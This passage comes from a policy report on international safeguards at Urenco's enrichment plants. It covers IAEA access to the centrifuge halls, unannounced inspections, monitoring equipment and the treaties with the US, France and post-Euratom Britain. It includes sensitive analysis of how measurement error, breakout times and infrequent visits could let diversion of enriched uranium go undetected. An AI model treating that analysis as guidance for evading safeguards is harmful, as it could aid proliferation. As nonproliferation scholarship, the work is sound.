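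If every month were like March, the 0.2% benchmark for measurement error would be about 13 kg of uranium-235 for the year. If the stocktaking found 6 kg less than the books show, the IAEA would state that 6 kg was unaccounted for and give the limits of accuracy. At Almelo's full capacity the benchmark would be about 82 kg, so the yearly balance has the same weakness there as at Georges Besse II.

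The IAEA reports its inspection results and conclusions to the Commission "for the use of the interested parties". Article 6 generally prevents the agency from passing information it obtains at Almelo to other states. Britain's one-third stake in Urenco therefore does not entitle it to demand the findings from the agency. Britain has to ask the company, or use the consultations and visits under Article VII of the Treaty of Almelo.

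## Letting inspectors into the centrifuge halls: the Hexapartite Safeguards Project

The 1973 agreement between Euratom and the IAEA entitled the agency to inspect Almelo, but it left many details to a facility attachment, including whether inspectors could enter the cascade halls. Two Urenco pilot plants, one Dutch and one German, had been running at the site since 1972, according to *The development and experience of safeguards* (1987). After the agreement took effect, IAEA inspectors came to Almelo and asked to go in, but were refused. In *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a series of recorded conversations from the US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a former IAEA official recalls the uproar that followed.

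The official says that inspectors working only outside the halls could give no assurance that nobody was diverting uranium or enriching it above the declared level.

### The deadlock over access

In 1972 an IAEA working group had called for inspectors to check cylinders at the boundary of the cascade area without going inside.

Boundary checks are good at finding a missing cylinder but much worse at finding highly enriched uranium. At 90% enrichment, a significant quantity is less than 28 kg of uranium. If an operator made that much from unrecorded uranium, the accounts for the declared cylinders would still balance.

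If the operator used declared uranium instead, the accounts would be 25 kg of uranium-235 short. The demonstration plant that followed the pilots at Almelo had a capacity of 200,000 SWU a year and a normal measurement error of about 3 kg, so a shortfall of this size would stand out. But it might not appear until the yearly stocktaking, long after the IAEA's one-month deadline. At Almelo's present size, the normal error of about 82 kg could hide the shortfall altogether.

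The owners had good reasons to keep inspectors out of the cascade halls. A visitor can see the size and number of the centrifuges and how the pipes connect them, and the IAEA recruits its inspectors from many countries. After the Khan affair, the partners knew how much damage a leak could do, and opening a Dutch hall could expose British and German work too.

The governments with centrifuges also disagreed about what safeguards were for. The United States differed with West Germany and Japan over whether inspectors should deal with undeclared material and activities at all. Inspectors can check declared uranium by measuring what enters and leaves the centrifuge hall, but to check for undeclared production, someone has to look inside.

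### Six governments and two inspectorates

*The Hexapartite Safeguards Project* (Walker, 2017) reconstructs the negotiations from documents released by the American, British and German governments. Walker found that disagreements among states and inspectorates, particularly over access to sensitive areas, had delayed a model safeguards approach for more than a decade before the project began.

Menzel, Boright and Brenner explained in 1980, in *Views on International Safeguards at Uranium Enrichment Plant*, that American officials wanted to prepare for effective IAEA safeguards without giving away sensitive information. That November, six governments that held centrifuge technology started the project with the IAEA and Euratom, according to Menzel's *Safeguards Approach for Gas Centrifuge Type Enrichment Plants*. The name "Hexapartite" refers only to the governments, which were Britain, West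 Germany, the Netherlands, the United States, Japan and Australia.

The project split the work among teams, with Team 3 studying the material balance and Team 4 studying access to the cascade halls. *Selection of Potential IAEA Inspection Strategies Involving Cascade Access* (Gordon, Stewart et al., 1981) is an American contribution prepared for Team 4 that uses a centrifuge plant planned for Portsmouth, Ohio, as its example. It covers only strategies with some access to the halls, because the team was to consider approaches without access later.

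Gordon and colleagues began with what an inspector could find inside:

- feed stations, or uranium waiting to enter them, that nobody had declared;
- undeclared tails or waste;
- undeclared places to withdraw product, or stocks of that product;
- changes to the centrifuges or the connections between them;
- highly enriched uranium in production.

Participants in the Hexapartite Safeguards Project gave the highest priority to detecting highly enriched uranium. They also noticed that watching the machines run helps inspectors detect highly enriched uranium but not undeclared uranium at ordinary reactor grade, because the machines do the same work whether or not the operator has declared the feed. To detect the undeclared uranium, inspectors need to find the extra cylinders or pipes.

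#### Comparing the options

The American engineers combined radiation measurements, visual checks and gas sampling with different inspection locations and ways of handling the equipment. They considered 290 combinations, judged 84 practicable, condensed these into 14 preliminary strategies, and then merged those that overlapped, leaving ten. They had not yet shown that any of the ten would work.

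Much of the comparison concerned who would handle the radiation instruments.

| Instrument | Who would handle it | Access for inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Inspectors install or supervise it, then service and check it | Repeated |
| Fixed | Inspectors install or supervise it, plant staff replace sealed parts, and inspectors check it remotely | Mainly during installation |
| Fixed | Plant staff install and service it, and inspectors check it remotely | Little or none |
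| Portable | Inspectors carry and use it | Repeated |
| Portable | Plant staff carry a sealed instrument while the inspector waits outside | None |

The options that kept inspectors out protected secrets best, but they depended on untested methods. No inspectorate had experience with the remote versions of the fixed monitors. Another option was to have plant staff carry a sealed instrument, which gave the instrument to the people whose work it was supposed to check. The inspector would need proof of where they had taken it and whether they had used it correctly at each point. Gordon and colleagues thought this option was the hardest technically and possibly unworkable.

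### The quarrel among Urenco's partners

The three Urenco governments tried to negotiate jointly, but according to Walker, they had great difficulty reconciling their positions on the main issues during the project's first year. Their attempts caused considerable tension and sometimes failed completely. By late 1981, Britain and West Germany feared that the Dutch would carry out threats to conclude a facility attachment for Almelo alone, against the other two governments' positions.

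A separate Dutch agreement would have been hard to reconcile with the Treaty of Almelo, under which the partners decide safeguards questions unanimously. But the Non-Proliferation Treaty obliged the Netherlands to accept IAEA safeguards at Almelo. Britain had no such obligation at Capenhurst, and the West German plant at Gronau did not begin production until 1985. This may explain why the Dutch were the most willing to settle. For Britain and West Germany, a Dutch agreement would have put shared technology at risk and set a precedent for their own plants.

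Walker sees a case that joint ownership hindered the efficient development of safeguards for Almelo. But he finds a stronger case that the partnership, combined with the limited access the project eventually agreed on, did more for non-proliferation than an approach negotiated without the Netherlands' partners would have.

The evidence is stronger for the delay than for the benefit, because documents record the arguments among the three governments, while the benefit depends on comparison with a hypothetical Dutch agreement. That agreement might have come sooner and allowed inspectors in more often, but it would have covered only one site, and the other partners could have refused to accept the same terms at their own.

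The project's common rule avoided that problem, but joint ownership of Urenco did not produce a rule for all six governments, since the United States, Japan and Australia owned none of the company. How much the partnership added depends on whether the partners restrain one another, and neither the Brazilian contract nor the Khan affair tested that. The partnership also did not cause all of the delay, because the wider dispute about access had already lasted more than ten years.

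### Limited-frequency unannounced access

On 4 February 1983, the project chose limited-frequency unannounced access (LFUA), which lets IAEA inspectors enter the cascade halls a few times a year without advance notice. *Gamma techniques for IAEA safeguards at centrifuge enrichment cascades* reports the project's conclusion that LFUA, combined with inspections outside the halls, would meet the agency's objectives effectively and efficiently while minimising the risk to secrets.

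All technology holders were to follow the same approach, so an operator that opened its halls could expect its competitors to do the same. Britain and the United States also committed to it, although the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not require them to.

Boyer (2014) gives the practical terms in a lecture, *Safeguards at Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants*. At plants with a capacity below 1,000 tonnes SWU (1 million SWU) a year, inspectors visit the centrifuge halls 4 to 12 times a year, and the operator must let them in within two hours of a request. The 1,000-tonne limit was high for the time, since Urenco's entire capacity in early 1980 was about 460 tonnes SWU a year.

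Two hours presumably gives the operator time to find an escort and cover sensitive equipment, but it leaves very little time to dismantle pipework and remove the evidence.

#### Inside the hall

The IAEA's 2019 guidance groups activities in the hall into those the inspector performs, those the inspector may observe, and those the operator should conceal. Inspectors look for undeclared places to feed or withdraw uranium, undocumented pipes leaving the area, and changes to the declared pipework. *Timely Verification at Large-scale Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants* (Goldston, Walker and Glaser, 2016) explains that inspectors compare what they see with photo albums of the layout they verified earlier.

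Inspectors also measure the enrichment of gas in the header pipes, which collect gas from the cascades. They must be able to trace each pipe by eye from the measuring point back to the cascade to confirm that they are measuring the right one. At some plants they can take gas samples too.

Inspectors can follow a fixed route that passes the pipes they need to see but keeps the centrifuge technology out of view. The IAEA accepts curtains or covers only where restricting access to a location would not protect the technology well enough. Designers can make this easier by putting sampling points along the route and minimizing openings into the process area. Where pipes run through spaces that inspectors cannot enter, removable panels can let them check the design, with sensors to alert the agency if anyone opens one.

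The visits supplement the ordinary inspections outside the halls. The IAEA aims to have all receipts and shipments available for checking, and to verify at least 20% of this flow, chosen at random.

### Two days or several weeks

Cochran notes that the IAEA uses its detection deadlines to decide how often to inspect. But simple arithmetic suggests that a centrifuge plant could make a significant quantity of highly enriched uranium in much less than the month allowed for detection.

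Take a plant with a capacity of 1,000 tonnes SWU a year that starts with natural uranium and leaves tails at 0.3%. Under these assumptions, Boyer calculates that 25 kg of uranium-235 in 90% enriched uranium takes 5.36 tonnes SWU, or roughly 5,400 SWU:

5,360 SWU ÷ 1,000,000 SWU a year × 365 days = about 2 days

With tails of 0.2% instead of 0.3%, the operator would extract more uranium-235 from each kilogram of feed but would need about 6,300 SWU, or 2.3 days. The plant's size matters much more, since at Almelo's current capacity of 5.1 million SWU a year, the calculation with 0.3% tails gives about nine hours.

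These times are lower limits, because they assume the whole plant can switch at once to making uranium enriched to 90%, with no loss of efficiency. Engineers design commercial cascades to enrich natural uranium to a few per cent. To go much further, the operator would have to change how the cascades connect, install new equipment for feeding and withdrawing uranium, and wait for the enrichment levels to settle. The cascades would also work less efficiently at high enrichment.

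Goldston and colleagues modelled these losses and found a production rate about half the ideal one, before adding conversion time. They still thought an operator might complete all the steps, including producing the first significant quantity, in days. A stock of finished reactor-grade uranium at the plant would shorten the process. They called their figures a qualitative guide, so the results suggest that a month may be too slow but don't establish an exact schedule.

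#### The odds of a well-timed visit

A simple calculation shows what 4 to 12 visits can achieve. If inspectors choose the day of each visit at random, and independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n visits falls within a period of d days is:

1 − (1 − d/365)ⁿ

| Length of the activity | 4 visits a year | 12 visits a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 2% | 6% |
| 14 days | 14% | 37% |
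| 30 days | 29% | 64% |

Inspectors would therefore be unlikely to arrive during a two-day production run. Even with 12 visits a year, there would be more than a one-in-three chance that none fell in a given month. Visiting on the first of every month would remove that risk, but the operator would know when to expect the inspectors.

The visits are a better deterrent than the table's two-day figures suggest, because inspectors do not have to arrive during production if they can recognise the preparations beforehand or the traces afterwards. An operator planning a short run would have to alter the pipes without knowing whether inspectors would ask to enter that afternoon, and then restore them before the next visit. However, this depends on inspectors noticing small changes in a very large and complicated hall.

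### A measurement that was not ready

The project recommended a go/no-go measurement inside the halls to confirm that the product was below 20% enrichment. A yes-or-no answer suits both sides because it addresses the main concern about weapons and reveals little else about the process.

It was difficult to build an instrument that could test whether the gas in a header pipe was enriched above 20%. *Application of the Limited Frequency-Unannounced Access Strategy Measurement Technology* (Swindle, 1985) describes an American two-phase method that used gamma rays for this test. Uranium deposits on the inside of a pipe also give off radiation, so an instrument has to distinguish the gas from the residue of earlier operations.

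In 1987, more than four years after the agreement, *The development and experience of safeguards* reported that inspections at Almelo and Gronau were running efficiently but that the measurements in the halls still needed research. The operators said they would welcome any quick, reliable method of confirming low enrichment, but experts disagreed about whether this was achievable. The governments had agreed to let inspectors into the halls before engineers had solved the measurement problem, and in the meantime inspectors relied more heavily on what they could see.

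The IAEA later approved a portable instrument, the cascade header enrichment monitor, and an installed one, the continuous enrichment monitor. The installed monitor partly made up for the time between inspectors' visits because it kept measuring while they were away. But some approved equipment does not suit every plant because it needs particular design features, such as a minimum pipe diameter. According to the IAEA, Capenhurst had removed its continuous monitor and was still awaiting a replacement in 2019.

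### Evidence that outlasts the visit

Environmental sampling, which began in 1996, made inspections less dependent on timing. A particle wiped from a surface can reveal a high-enrichment run even if it ended before the inspectors arrived.

The method also involves delays, because the samples have to travel to a laboratory. It reveals little about undeclared production at normal reactor grade, since inspectors already expect to find particles of that grade. At Capenhurst, where Britain once enriched uranium for weapons, particles left from that work could complicate the results.

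A "mailbox" system addresses a different gap, the movement of cylinders between inspections. The operator logs each change in a secure record soon after it happens, for example within a day of filling a cylinder, and cannot withdraw or alter the entry. The cylinder then stays in an agreed place for a set time. Inspectors arrive at random times and compare some of the cylinders with the entries. This can provide the same level of verification with fewer days at the plant.

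The operator must commit to a figure before knowing whether anyone will check it, so a false entry risks detection. But if the operator never records a cylinder in the mailbox, there is no entry to check, so inspectors need other ways to detect unrecorded uranium, including visits to the cascade halls.

#### Monitors that work without an inspector

Boyer, Erpenbeck and colleagues argued in *Defining the Needs for Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants Advanced Safeguards* that the IAEA needed better methods to verify declared production and to detect both undeclared reactor-grade uranium and highly enriched uranium. Inspectors were using instruments that worked only with an operator present. Three kinds of unattended equipment could fill much of that gap.

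An online enrichment monitor sits on a header pipe and determines the enrichment of the gas inside from its temperature, its pressure and the gamma rays emitted by its uranium-235. The monitor can raise an alarm about over-enriched uranium in that pipe before the next inspection, but it does not measure how much gas flows through.

Load cells provide part of the missing information by continuously weighing the cylinders that feed the plant and collect its output. In *Load cell monitoring in Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants*, Carchon, Dechamp and colleagues describe how inspectors could use the weights to judge whether the plant was operating as declared. Together with enrichment monitors, load cells would allow an almost continuous material balance. But the operator shares control of the equipment, so Goldston and colleagues proposed separate flow meters under IAEA seal.

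Automatic cylinder stations would measure the total uranium and the uranium-235 in cylinders arriving at the plant or ready to leave. The IAEA could then release finished cylinders without sending an inspector. Operators would save time, and the plant would hold less enriched uranium that someone could put back into the cascades.

In 2016 the enrichment monitors were just entering use, while shared weighing systems and cylinder stations were still under development. Even together, these instruments could not show inspectors why part of a plant had stopped. Operators take machines out of service for ordinary maintenance, and the IAEA could not send inspectors every time. Goldston and colleagues suggested remote seals, detectors for the gas that escapes when someone opens a pipe, and cameras with software that reports changes in layout without releasing pictures.

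They also proposed limiting the data that leaves the plant. Every six hours or so, each instrument would send only two bits, showing whether it was working and whether the plant appeared normal or needed a human check. This would reveal very little about the technology, but the system would depend heavily on each alarm being reliable. The large plant they modelled would need 24 enrichment monitors, together sending about 35,000 reports a year. If one in a thousand were a false alarm, inspectors would face around 35 a year, far more than the original 4 to 12 visits.

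Inspectors could respond to an alarm by requesting access at two hours' notice, but they would first have to reach the plant, so Goldston and colleagues suggested stationing some nearby. If the operator refused entry or inspectors found serious misuse, the IAEA's director general could convene the Board of Governors within hours.

#### Current practice and a moving limit

The IAEA approach described in 2019 still includes unannounced access, alongside yearly stocktaking, interim inspections, design checks, cameras, seals and environmental samples. The newer methods supplement the project's compromise, making it less dependent on an inspector happening to arrive on the right day.

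Developing safeguards instruments requires somewhere to test them without interrupting a commercial plant. In August 2024, Urenco hosted the IAEA and the British, Dutch, German and American governments at Capenhurst to mark the development of a centre for testing verification technology and training people to use it (Urenco, 2024). The centre occupies a decommissioned enrichment plant, and Urenco expected it to be fully operational in 2025, according to Nuclear News' *Decommissioned enrichment plant gets second life as safeguards training center* (2024).

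Commercial plants are now larger than the one the project was designed around. WISE Uranium Project's *Current Issues* notes that a single hall Urenco plans to add at Almelo will have a capacity of about 750,000 SWU a year. That is three quarters of the 1,000-tonne capacity limit for which the figure of 4 to 12 visits was given.

The declared enrichment level is rising too. Capenhurst has produced uranium at up to 5% but is preparing to go to 7.5%, starting with a trial at 7%, according to *Capenhurst Works UUK Inspection ID 54251* (2026) from ONR, the British nuclear regulator. Particles at 7% would once have been evidence of misuse there, but after the change inspectors will also need to know when the operator made them.

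The project's 20% test will be harder to apply to the uranium enriched to up to 19.75% that Urenco plans to offer from 2031. An instrument accurate to 3% could measure 19.75% uranium as anything from about 19.2% to 20.3%. The instrument would still easily distinguish this uranium from weapons-grade material, but it could not reliably show whether the enrichment was above or below 20%.

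## Urenco's agreements with the United States and France, and Britain's exit from Euratom

Through the 1980s, every Urenco plant was in one of the three countries that had signed the Treaty of Almelo, so the same governments controlled the technology, hosted the plants and dealt with the inspectors. Since then, Urenco has built a plant in the United States, France has acquired half of the company that makes the centrifuges, and Britain has left Euratom.

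### A European plant in New Mexico

Urenco had to send secret information to the United States before anyone could plan a plant there. In April 1990 the three Urenco governments and the United States agreed on how to protect that information (UK Government, *Agreement between the Three Governments of the United Kingdom of Great Britain*, 1990). They signed a full agreement in Washington on 24 July 1992. It entered into force on 1 February 1995, according to the Dutch treaty database (Verdragenbank, *Agreement between the three Governments of the Kingdom of the Netherlands*, 1992).

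The original site was in Louisiana, and the licensed operator is still called Louisiana Energy Services. Construction at Eunice, New Mexico, began in 2006 and enrichment in 2010, according to Power Magazine. The plant now meets about a third of the enrichment needs of American power reactors, according to *Nuclear Fuel* (2026) by GAO, the US Congress's audit office. In June 2026 Urenco announced that it would enlarge the plant by nearly half (ExchangeMonitor, *Urenco USA sets expanded uranium enrichment capacity plans into motion*, 2026).

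The German law approving the Washington agreement, *Gesetz zu der Vereinbarung vom 24. Juli 1992* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 1994), contains the agreement's text. Article III allows only "peaceful, non-explosive purposes" for the transferred centrifuges and designs, the plant, the uranium in it, the enriched uranium it produces, and any plutonium that a reactor makes from that enriched uranium. The United States may export the material only if the receiving government gives equivalent assurances, and may pass the centrifuge technology only to the other parties.

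The agreement's first 30 years ended in early 2025. The Dutch database shows no termination, so the automatic extension presumably runs until 2040. The United States would keep its main duties even if the agreement ended, because the articles on peaceful use, safeguards, transfers and secrecy continue for as long as any of the technology or material remains under American control.

#### The regulator and the secrets

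The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses the plant, as it would an American-owned one. The licence limits how far the plant may enrich uranium, so Urenco needed the NRC's permission to go from 5.5% to 10%. The NRC gave permission on 30 September 2025, according to Nuclear News' *Urenco USA gets OK to enrich uranium up to 10 percent* (2025).

The European governments agreed to supply the information that American law requires for licensing a plant. Their secret documents go first to the NRC, which must protect them at least as well as the Europeans do. The NRC may not lower their classification without the consent of the agency that represents the three governments.

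Information coming back to Europe was a harder problem. American law treats some data from the plant as "Restricted Data", a category of nuclear secrets, even when the data describes a European machine. The four governments agreed that Urenco could see such data only if it contained nothing new to the company. An annex sets out the procedure:

1. Urenco writes a guide to the secret data it expects the plant to generate, based on its experience elsewhere. The guide includes the normal range, the extremes and the known types of malfunction, and the US government must accept it.
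2. A classification specialist whom the NRC has approved compares the plant's data with the guide before the data goes to Urenco.
3. If something falls outside the guide, the specialist holds it back and the US government assesses whether it is new.
4. NRC staff audit the data already sent, every year or at another regular interval.

If a centrifuge at Eunice failed in a way Urenco had never seen in Europe, the company might have to wait for American permission to study the records. The governments considered this a remote possibility. They acknowledged that the screening would be incomplete, because Urenco's technicians work at the plant and may see the data before the specialist does.

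If secret information leaks, the NRC must inform the European governments without delay. The Dutch had a similar duty in the Khan affair but did not meet it. Only the United States can investigate and prosecute a leak on its territory, although it must try to let the Europeans submit evidence.

#### Whether the IAEA inspects the plant

The IAEA inspects American civil plants only under a voluntary offer. The Washington agreement requires the American government to put the Eunice plant on the list of those the agency may choose to inspect. Carrying out the offer counts as meeting the requirement for international safeguards, even if the agency never chooses Eunice.

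The four governments also declared that Eunice should be under IAEA safeguards equivalent to those at Urenco's European plants, and promised their "best endeavors" to achieve this. They could not promise more, because the IAEA is not a party to the agreement and decides where to spend its inspection budget. Eunice is eligible for IAEA inspection, but the treaty record does not establish that the agency has ever selected it, so Urenco's governments can count only on the NRC's checks.

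### The dispute over tritium

American nuclear warheads contain tritium, a form of hydrogen that increases their explosive power. About 5.5% of it decays each year, so the United States has to keep making more. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal electricity company, makes it by inserting rods that contain lithium into reactors that also generate electricity. Neutrons from the enriched uranium fuel turn some of the lithium into tritium.

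Urenco had a contract to enrich uranium for TVA, which raised the question of whether TVA could use that uranium while making tritium. Todd Garvey, a lawyer at the Congressional Research Service, examined the treaty text for a member of Congress and found that it supports two readings (*Peaceful Use Restrictions on Uranium Enriched at the Urenco Uranium Enrichment Facility*, 2012).

On a broad reading, the Washington agreement forbids this use of the uranium, because it would help produce a component of warheads and Article III says the uranium shall "only" be used peacefully. On this reading, it does not matter that the reactor mainly produces electricity. Garvey saw two objections. If the article covered every later use of the uranium, a separate clause about plutonium made from it would be unnecessary. The same logic might stop a power station from selling electricity to a military base.

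On a narrow reading, the limit covers only Urenco's enriched uranium and any plutonium made from it, so it does not cover tritium. Urenco's lawyers had briefly made a similar argument to the American government in 2008. Urenco, which wanted to sell the uranium, thus interpreted the limit more loosely than the host government did.

The broad reading seems closer to the text. The narrow reading explains why tritium itself is unrestricted, but the enriched uranium is restricted, and making tritium for warheads is a use of that uranium. The agreement names no court to settle the question and only requires the governments to consult.

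The Department of Energy has used only "unobligated" uranium for tritium, meaning uranium not covered by a promise to another country about peaceful use. GAO's *Interagency Review Needed to Update U.S. Position on Enriched Uranium* (2014) found that this practice rested partly on law and partly on policy. Officials did not want to set a precedent for other countries that might use purchased uranium for military purposes.

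By then the last American plant able to produce unobligated uranium had closed, and the auditors recommended that the government review its position. The restriction still stands twelve years later, and GAO reported in August 2026 that the government cannot use Eunice's output for national security purposes. Existing stocks should last until the early 2040s, after which the government wants new capacity of 500,000 SWU a year for tritium and 1.2 million for naval reactors.

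The tritium requirement is only about a tenth of Eunice's 2023 capacity of 4.9 million SWU a year. The US government estimates that its three enrichment projects for national security will cost about $140 billion through 2105. Much of that is for naval fuel, which Eunice has no licence to make, so the figure greatly overstates the cost of keeping the promise about tritium. But the projects show that the United States plans to build other plants instead of asking Urenco's governments to relax the rule.

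Centrus, an American company, runs 16 American-designed centrifuges in Ohio, but its representatives told the auditors that a foreign part in the machines keeps their output from being unobligated. The government has not decided whether fuel for small reactors at military bases must also be unobligated.

### France and the Enrichment Technology Company

France obtained the centrifuges for Georges Besse II by joining Urenco in the Enrichment Technology Company (ETC), under a treaty signed in Cardiff on 12 July 2005 (UK Government, *Agreement between the Governments of the United Kingdom of Great Britain*, 2007). Areva, Orano's predecessor, took half of ETC.

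Urenco and Orano make centrifuges jointly through ETC, but they run their own plants and compete for customers. Each is entitled to as many centrifuges as it certifies it needs. The governments must also ensure that ETC does not discriminate between customers or plants in the four countries, since otherwise one competitor might get better machines or earlier delivery.

A Quadripartite Committee supervises ETC. Britain, the Netherlands, Germany and France have one vote each, and every decision must be unanimous. The committee decides on secrecy rules and on any transfer of ETC's technology outside the four countries. It must also approve changes in the control of ETC and the location of its factories.

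The committee does not supervise the enrichment business. It has no power over where Orano sells uranium, and the Joint Committee created by the Treaty of Almelo still oversees Urenco's plants. France therefore gained a veto over centrifuge exports but not over Urenco fuel contracts such as the one with Brazil.

#### Black-box supply

Under black-box supply, the recipient may use equipment but may not learn its design. Article VII of the Cardiff agreement applies this principle to ETC's owners, though the agreement does not use the term. It requires the four governments to ensure that no shareholder gains access to secret information by owning shares, directly or indirectly. Orano owns half of ETC and runs thousands of its machines, but this does not give it a right to the drawings.

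French citizens who need secret information for their work can get clearance from their national agency, on the same terms as British, Dutch and German citizens. Anyone else needs the agreement of the whole committee. France also votes on the rules of secrecy, which Iran could never do at Eurodif.

An operator still learns from running a machine it did not design. The American data guide covers operating conditions, performance and defects, all of which could help a rival developer. The Cardiff agreement sends this knowledge back to the manufacturer, ETC, by requiring the governments to help it obtain any technology that arises in a plant using its centrifuges.

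#### What France promised

France agreed that plants on its territory using ETC technology would not produce weapons-grade uranium for nuclear weapons. It also agreed to place those plants under IAEA safeguards and keep them there. The Eurodif plant had no such guarantee. If France withheld Georges Besse II from safeguards, it would break a promise to three neighbours, which could then take the matter to the committee and perhaps to arbitration.

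The limits on use now vary with the country where the centrifuges stand.

| Host state | Limit on use of the plants | IAEA safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands and Germany | No help towards acquiring nuclear weapons, and no weapons-grade uranium for weapons | Compulsory |
| Britain | No weapons-grade uranium for weapons | Under a voluntary offer |
| France | No weapons-grade uranium for weapons | Promised to the other three governments |
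| United States | Peaceful, non-explosive purposes only | Plants must be on the list of eligible sites |

The difference in wording has practical effects. Georges Besse II supplies low-enriched uranium for French naval reactors, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *United Kingdom asks Urenco to support its military enrichment program* (2026). The Cardiff agreement permits this military use because the uranium is not for weapons. The American government does not use uranium from Eunice for its own navy.

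### The Paris agreement

The Washington agreement covered a single plant, and France was not a party to it. Urenco and Areva wanted the option of building more plants in the United States with ETC centrifuges, so the four European governments signed a further agreement with the US government in Paris on 24 February 2011, which entered into force on 31 January 2012. According to the UK Government's *Agreement between the Government of the United States of America* (2012), the Paris agreement applies to any such plant except Eunice, which stays under the Washington agreement.

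The limit on use is the same, but the commitment to IAEA inspection is slightly weaker. The governments again say the plants should have safeguards equivalent to those in Europe, but only as far as the American arrangement with the IAEA allows. They also no longer promise to use their best endeavours.

The main addition limits which Europeans may see data from an American plant. Urenco and Areva have different experience, so the data might be familiar to one and new to the other. If it is new only to Areva, the United States may send it to ETC, but ETC may not show it to French citizens. If it is new only to Urenco, ETC may not show it to British, Dutch or German citizens. ETC might therefore have to divide its staff by nationality, even though they work on the same machines.

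Orano announced in September 2024 that it planned to build an enrichment plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, which could start operating in the 2030s. If the plant uses ETC centrifuges, the Paris agreement should apply, because it defines Areva to include the company's legal successors.

### Capenhurst after Euratom

Britain left Euratom and the European Union on 31 January 2020, but Euratom's rules continued to apply in Britain until the end of that year. Urenco's ownership did not change. From 31 December 2020, Capenhurst's operator sent its nuclear material accounts to ONR, the British nuclear regulator, instead of the European Commission. ONR also took over the routine inspections, and it now deals with the IAEA on Britain's behalf.

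A new safeguards agreement between Britain and the IAEA took effect the same day, replacing the one that had included Euratom. It is still a voluntary offer, which lets the IAEA choose whether to inspect Capenhurst. Since Euratom's inspectors no longer go there, only inspections by Britain are guaranteed, and the British government owns a third of Urenco.

The end of Euratom inspections at Capenhurst matters more to the Dutch and German governments than to Britain. They used to have European inspectors there who did not answer to the British government. They can still use the consultations and visits in Article VII of the Treaty of Almelo, but they would have to request them.

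#### What Britain now declares

An additional protocol, published in the UK Government's *Protocol Additional to the Agreement between the United Kingdom of Great Britain* (2024), also took effect on 31 December 2020. It mainly helps the IAEA learn about non-nuclear-weapon states through their dealings with Britain. Britain must declare government-funded or government-controlled research on the nuclear fuel cycle only if it involves such a state, as centrifuge research with Dutch or German partners would.

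Every three months, Britain must also report any specified nuclear equipment it exports to non-nuclear-weapon states, giving the quantity and intended location. Shipments of listed equipment from Capenhurst to Almelo or Gronau would go into this report, but shipments to Tricastin or Eunice would not, because France and the United States have nuclear weapons.

The protocol lets IAEA inspectors visit any place in a British plant that the agency has selected, with the same notice periods as in the EU. For many other locations, Britain need only make every reasonable effort to satisfy the agency if it cannot provide access.

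#### Uranium already at the plant, and uranium on the move

Britain's exit from Euratom did not require moving the uranium at Capenhurst. Under the Euratom Treaty, Euratom had legally owned the enriched uranium in civil use in Britain, while companies had the right to use it. The agreement on Britain's withdrawal from the European Union transferred ownership to those companies.

Promises to supplier countries about peaceful use also continued, but Britain needed its own agreements for future trade. One with Canada entered into force on 31 December 2020 (UK Government, *Agreement between the Government of the United Kingdom of Great Britain*, 2023). The preamble to a 2018 agreement with the United States mentions both the Washington and Paris agreements (UK Government, 2018).

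A cylinder shipped from Capenhurst to Almelo or Gronau now moves from one safeguards system to another. The Commission used to receive reports from both the sender and the recipient. Now the British operator reports the shipment to ONR and the Dutch or German operator reports the receipt to the Commission, so the two authorities must cooperate to explain any difference between the reports. Britain and Euratom concluded a nuclear cooperation agreement at the end of 2020 that provides a legal basis for this trade.

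#### Whether the Treaty of Almelo needed changing

Britain signed the Treaty of Almelo in 1970 but joined Euratom only in 1973, so the treaty did not rely on Euratom for safeguards at Capenhurst. After Britain left Euratom, the original wording fitted Britain's position again, and the partners did not need to amend the treaty.

The later Washington, Cardiff and Paris agreements needed no amendment either, because their safeguards clauses do not depend on British membership of Euratom. The Cardiff agreement, for example, requires safeguards consistent with each government's international obligations, whatever those are at the time. The preambles to all three agreements describe Britain as a party to the Euratom Treaty, which is no longer true.

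### Duties that follow the territory or the technology

The American plant, the French plant and Capenhurst suggest fairly clearly that the host state is responsible for duties that require officials at the plant, while limits on what anyone may do with the centrifuges apply wherever the centrifuges go.

| Duty | What it follows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing the plant | Territory | The NRC decides how far Eunice may enrich uranium |
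| Accounting and inspection | Territory | ONR replaced the Commission at Capenhurst |
| Prosecuting a leak | Territory | Only the United States can prosecute a leak at Eunice |
| Limits on use | Technology | The limits at Eunice outlast the Washington agreement |
| Keeping designs secret | Technology | The NRC needs European consent to lower a classification |
| Passing designs on | Technology | Eunice's technology may go only to parties to the agreement |

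Urenco's governments still depend on the host state to carry out the duties that come with the technology. They can refuse to let the NRC declassify a drawing, but they cannot search an engineer's home in New Mexico. The governments also decided how strictly to limit the technology's use, and they demanded less of Britain than of the United States.

#### Britain's request for submarine fuel

On 29 June 2026 Urenco announced that the British government had formally asked it to help re-establish a supply of nuclear fuel for defence. British submarine reactors run on weapons-grade uranium. Britain stopped making its own in 1962 and has since relied on the United States, which stopped producing highly enriched uranium in 1992 and now has to plan for its own future needs.

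The International Panel on Fissile Materials concluded that the treaties do not prohibit enriching uranium for submarine fuel at Capenhurst. The Treaty of Almelo's limit on weapons-grade uranium does not cover submarine fuel. The Panel still thought Urenco's partners were unlikely to accept military production at Capenhurst, and considered a separate British plant with ETC centrifuges more practical. Almelo's ban on enrichment outside the partnership would not apply to such a plant, because it covers only commercial work.

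The Panel also found no restriction in the Cardiff agreement on British military use of ETC's technology. This may slightly overstate Britain's freedom, because Article IX bars each government from using information transferred to it under the agreement for anything except the ETC collaboration, unless the others agree. Britain could perhaps run purchased centrifuges without access to their designs and stay within this rule, but it could not freely use the designs themselves.

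The Dutch foreign minister told parliament on the day of the announcement that Urenco was obliged to cooperate. The minister said that when the partners founded the company, Britain had reserved the right to use the technology for national defence. Germany had made no public statement by July, when the Panel wrote its analysis. The Panel thought France was very unlikely to object, because France itself used Georges Besse II for naval fuel.

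The partners could still try to block the supply of centrifuges through their representatives in ETC. This would be harder for Germany, because two utilities hold the German shares in Urenco. It would also be a company decision rather than a vote under a treaty, so the public might never learn how each government had acted.

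## Shared enrichment at Angarsk and in proposals for Iran

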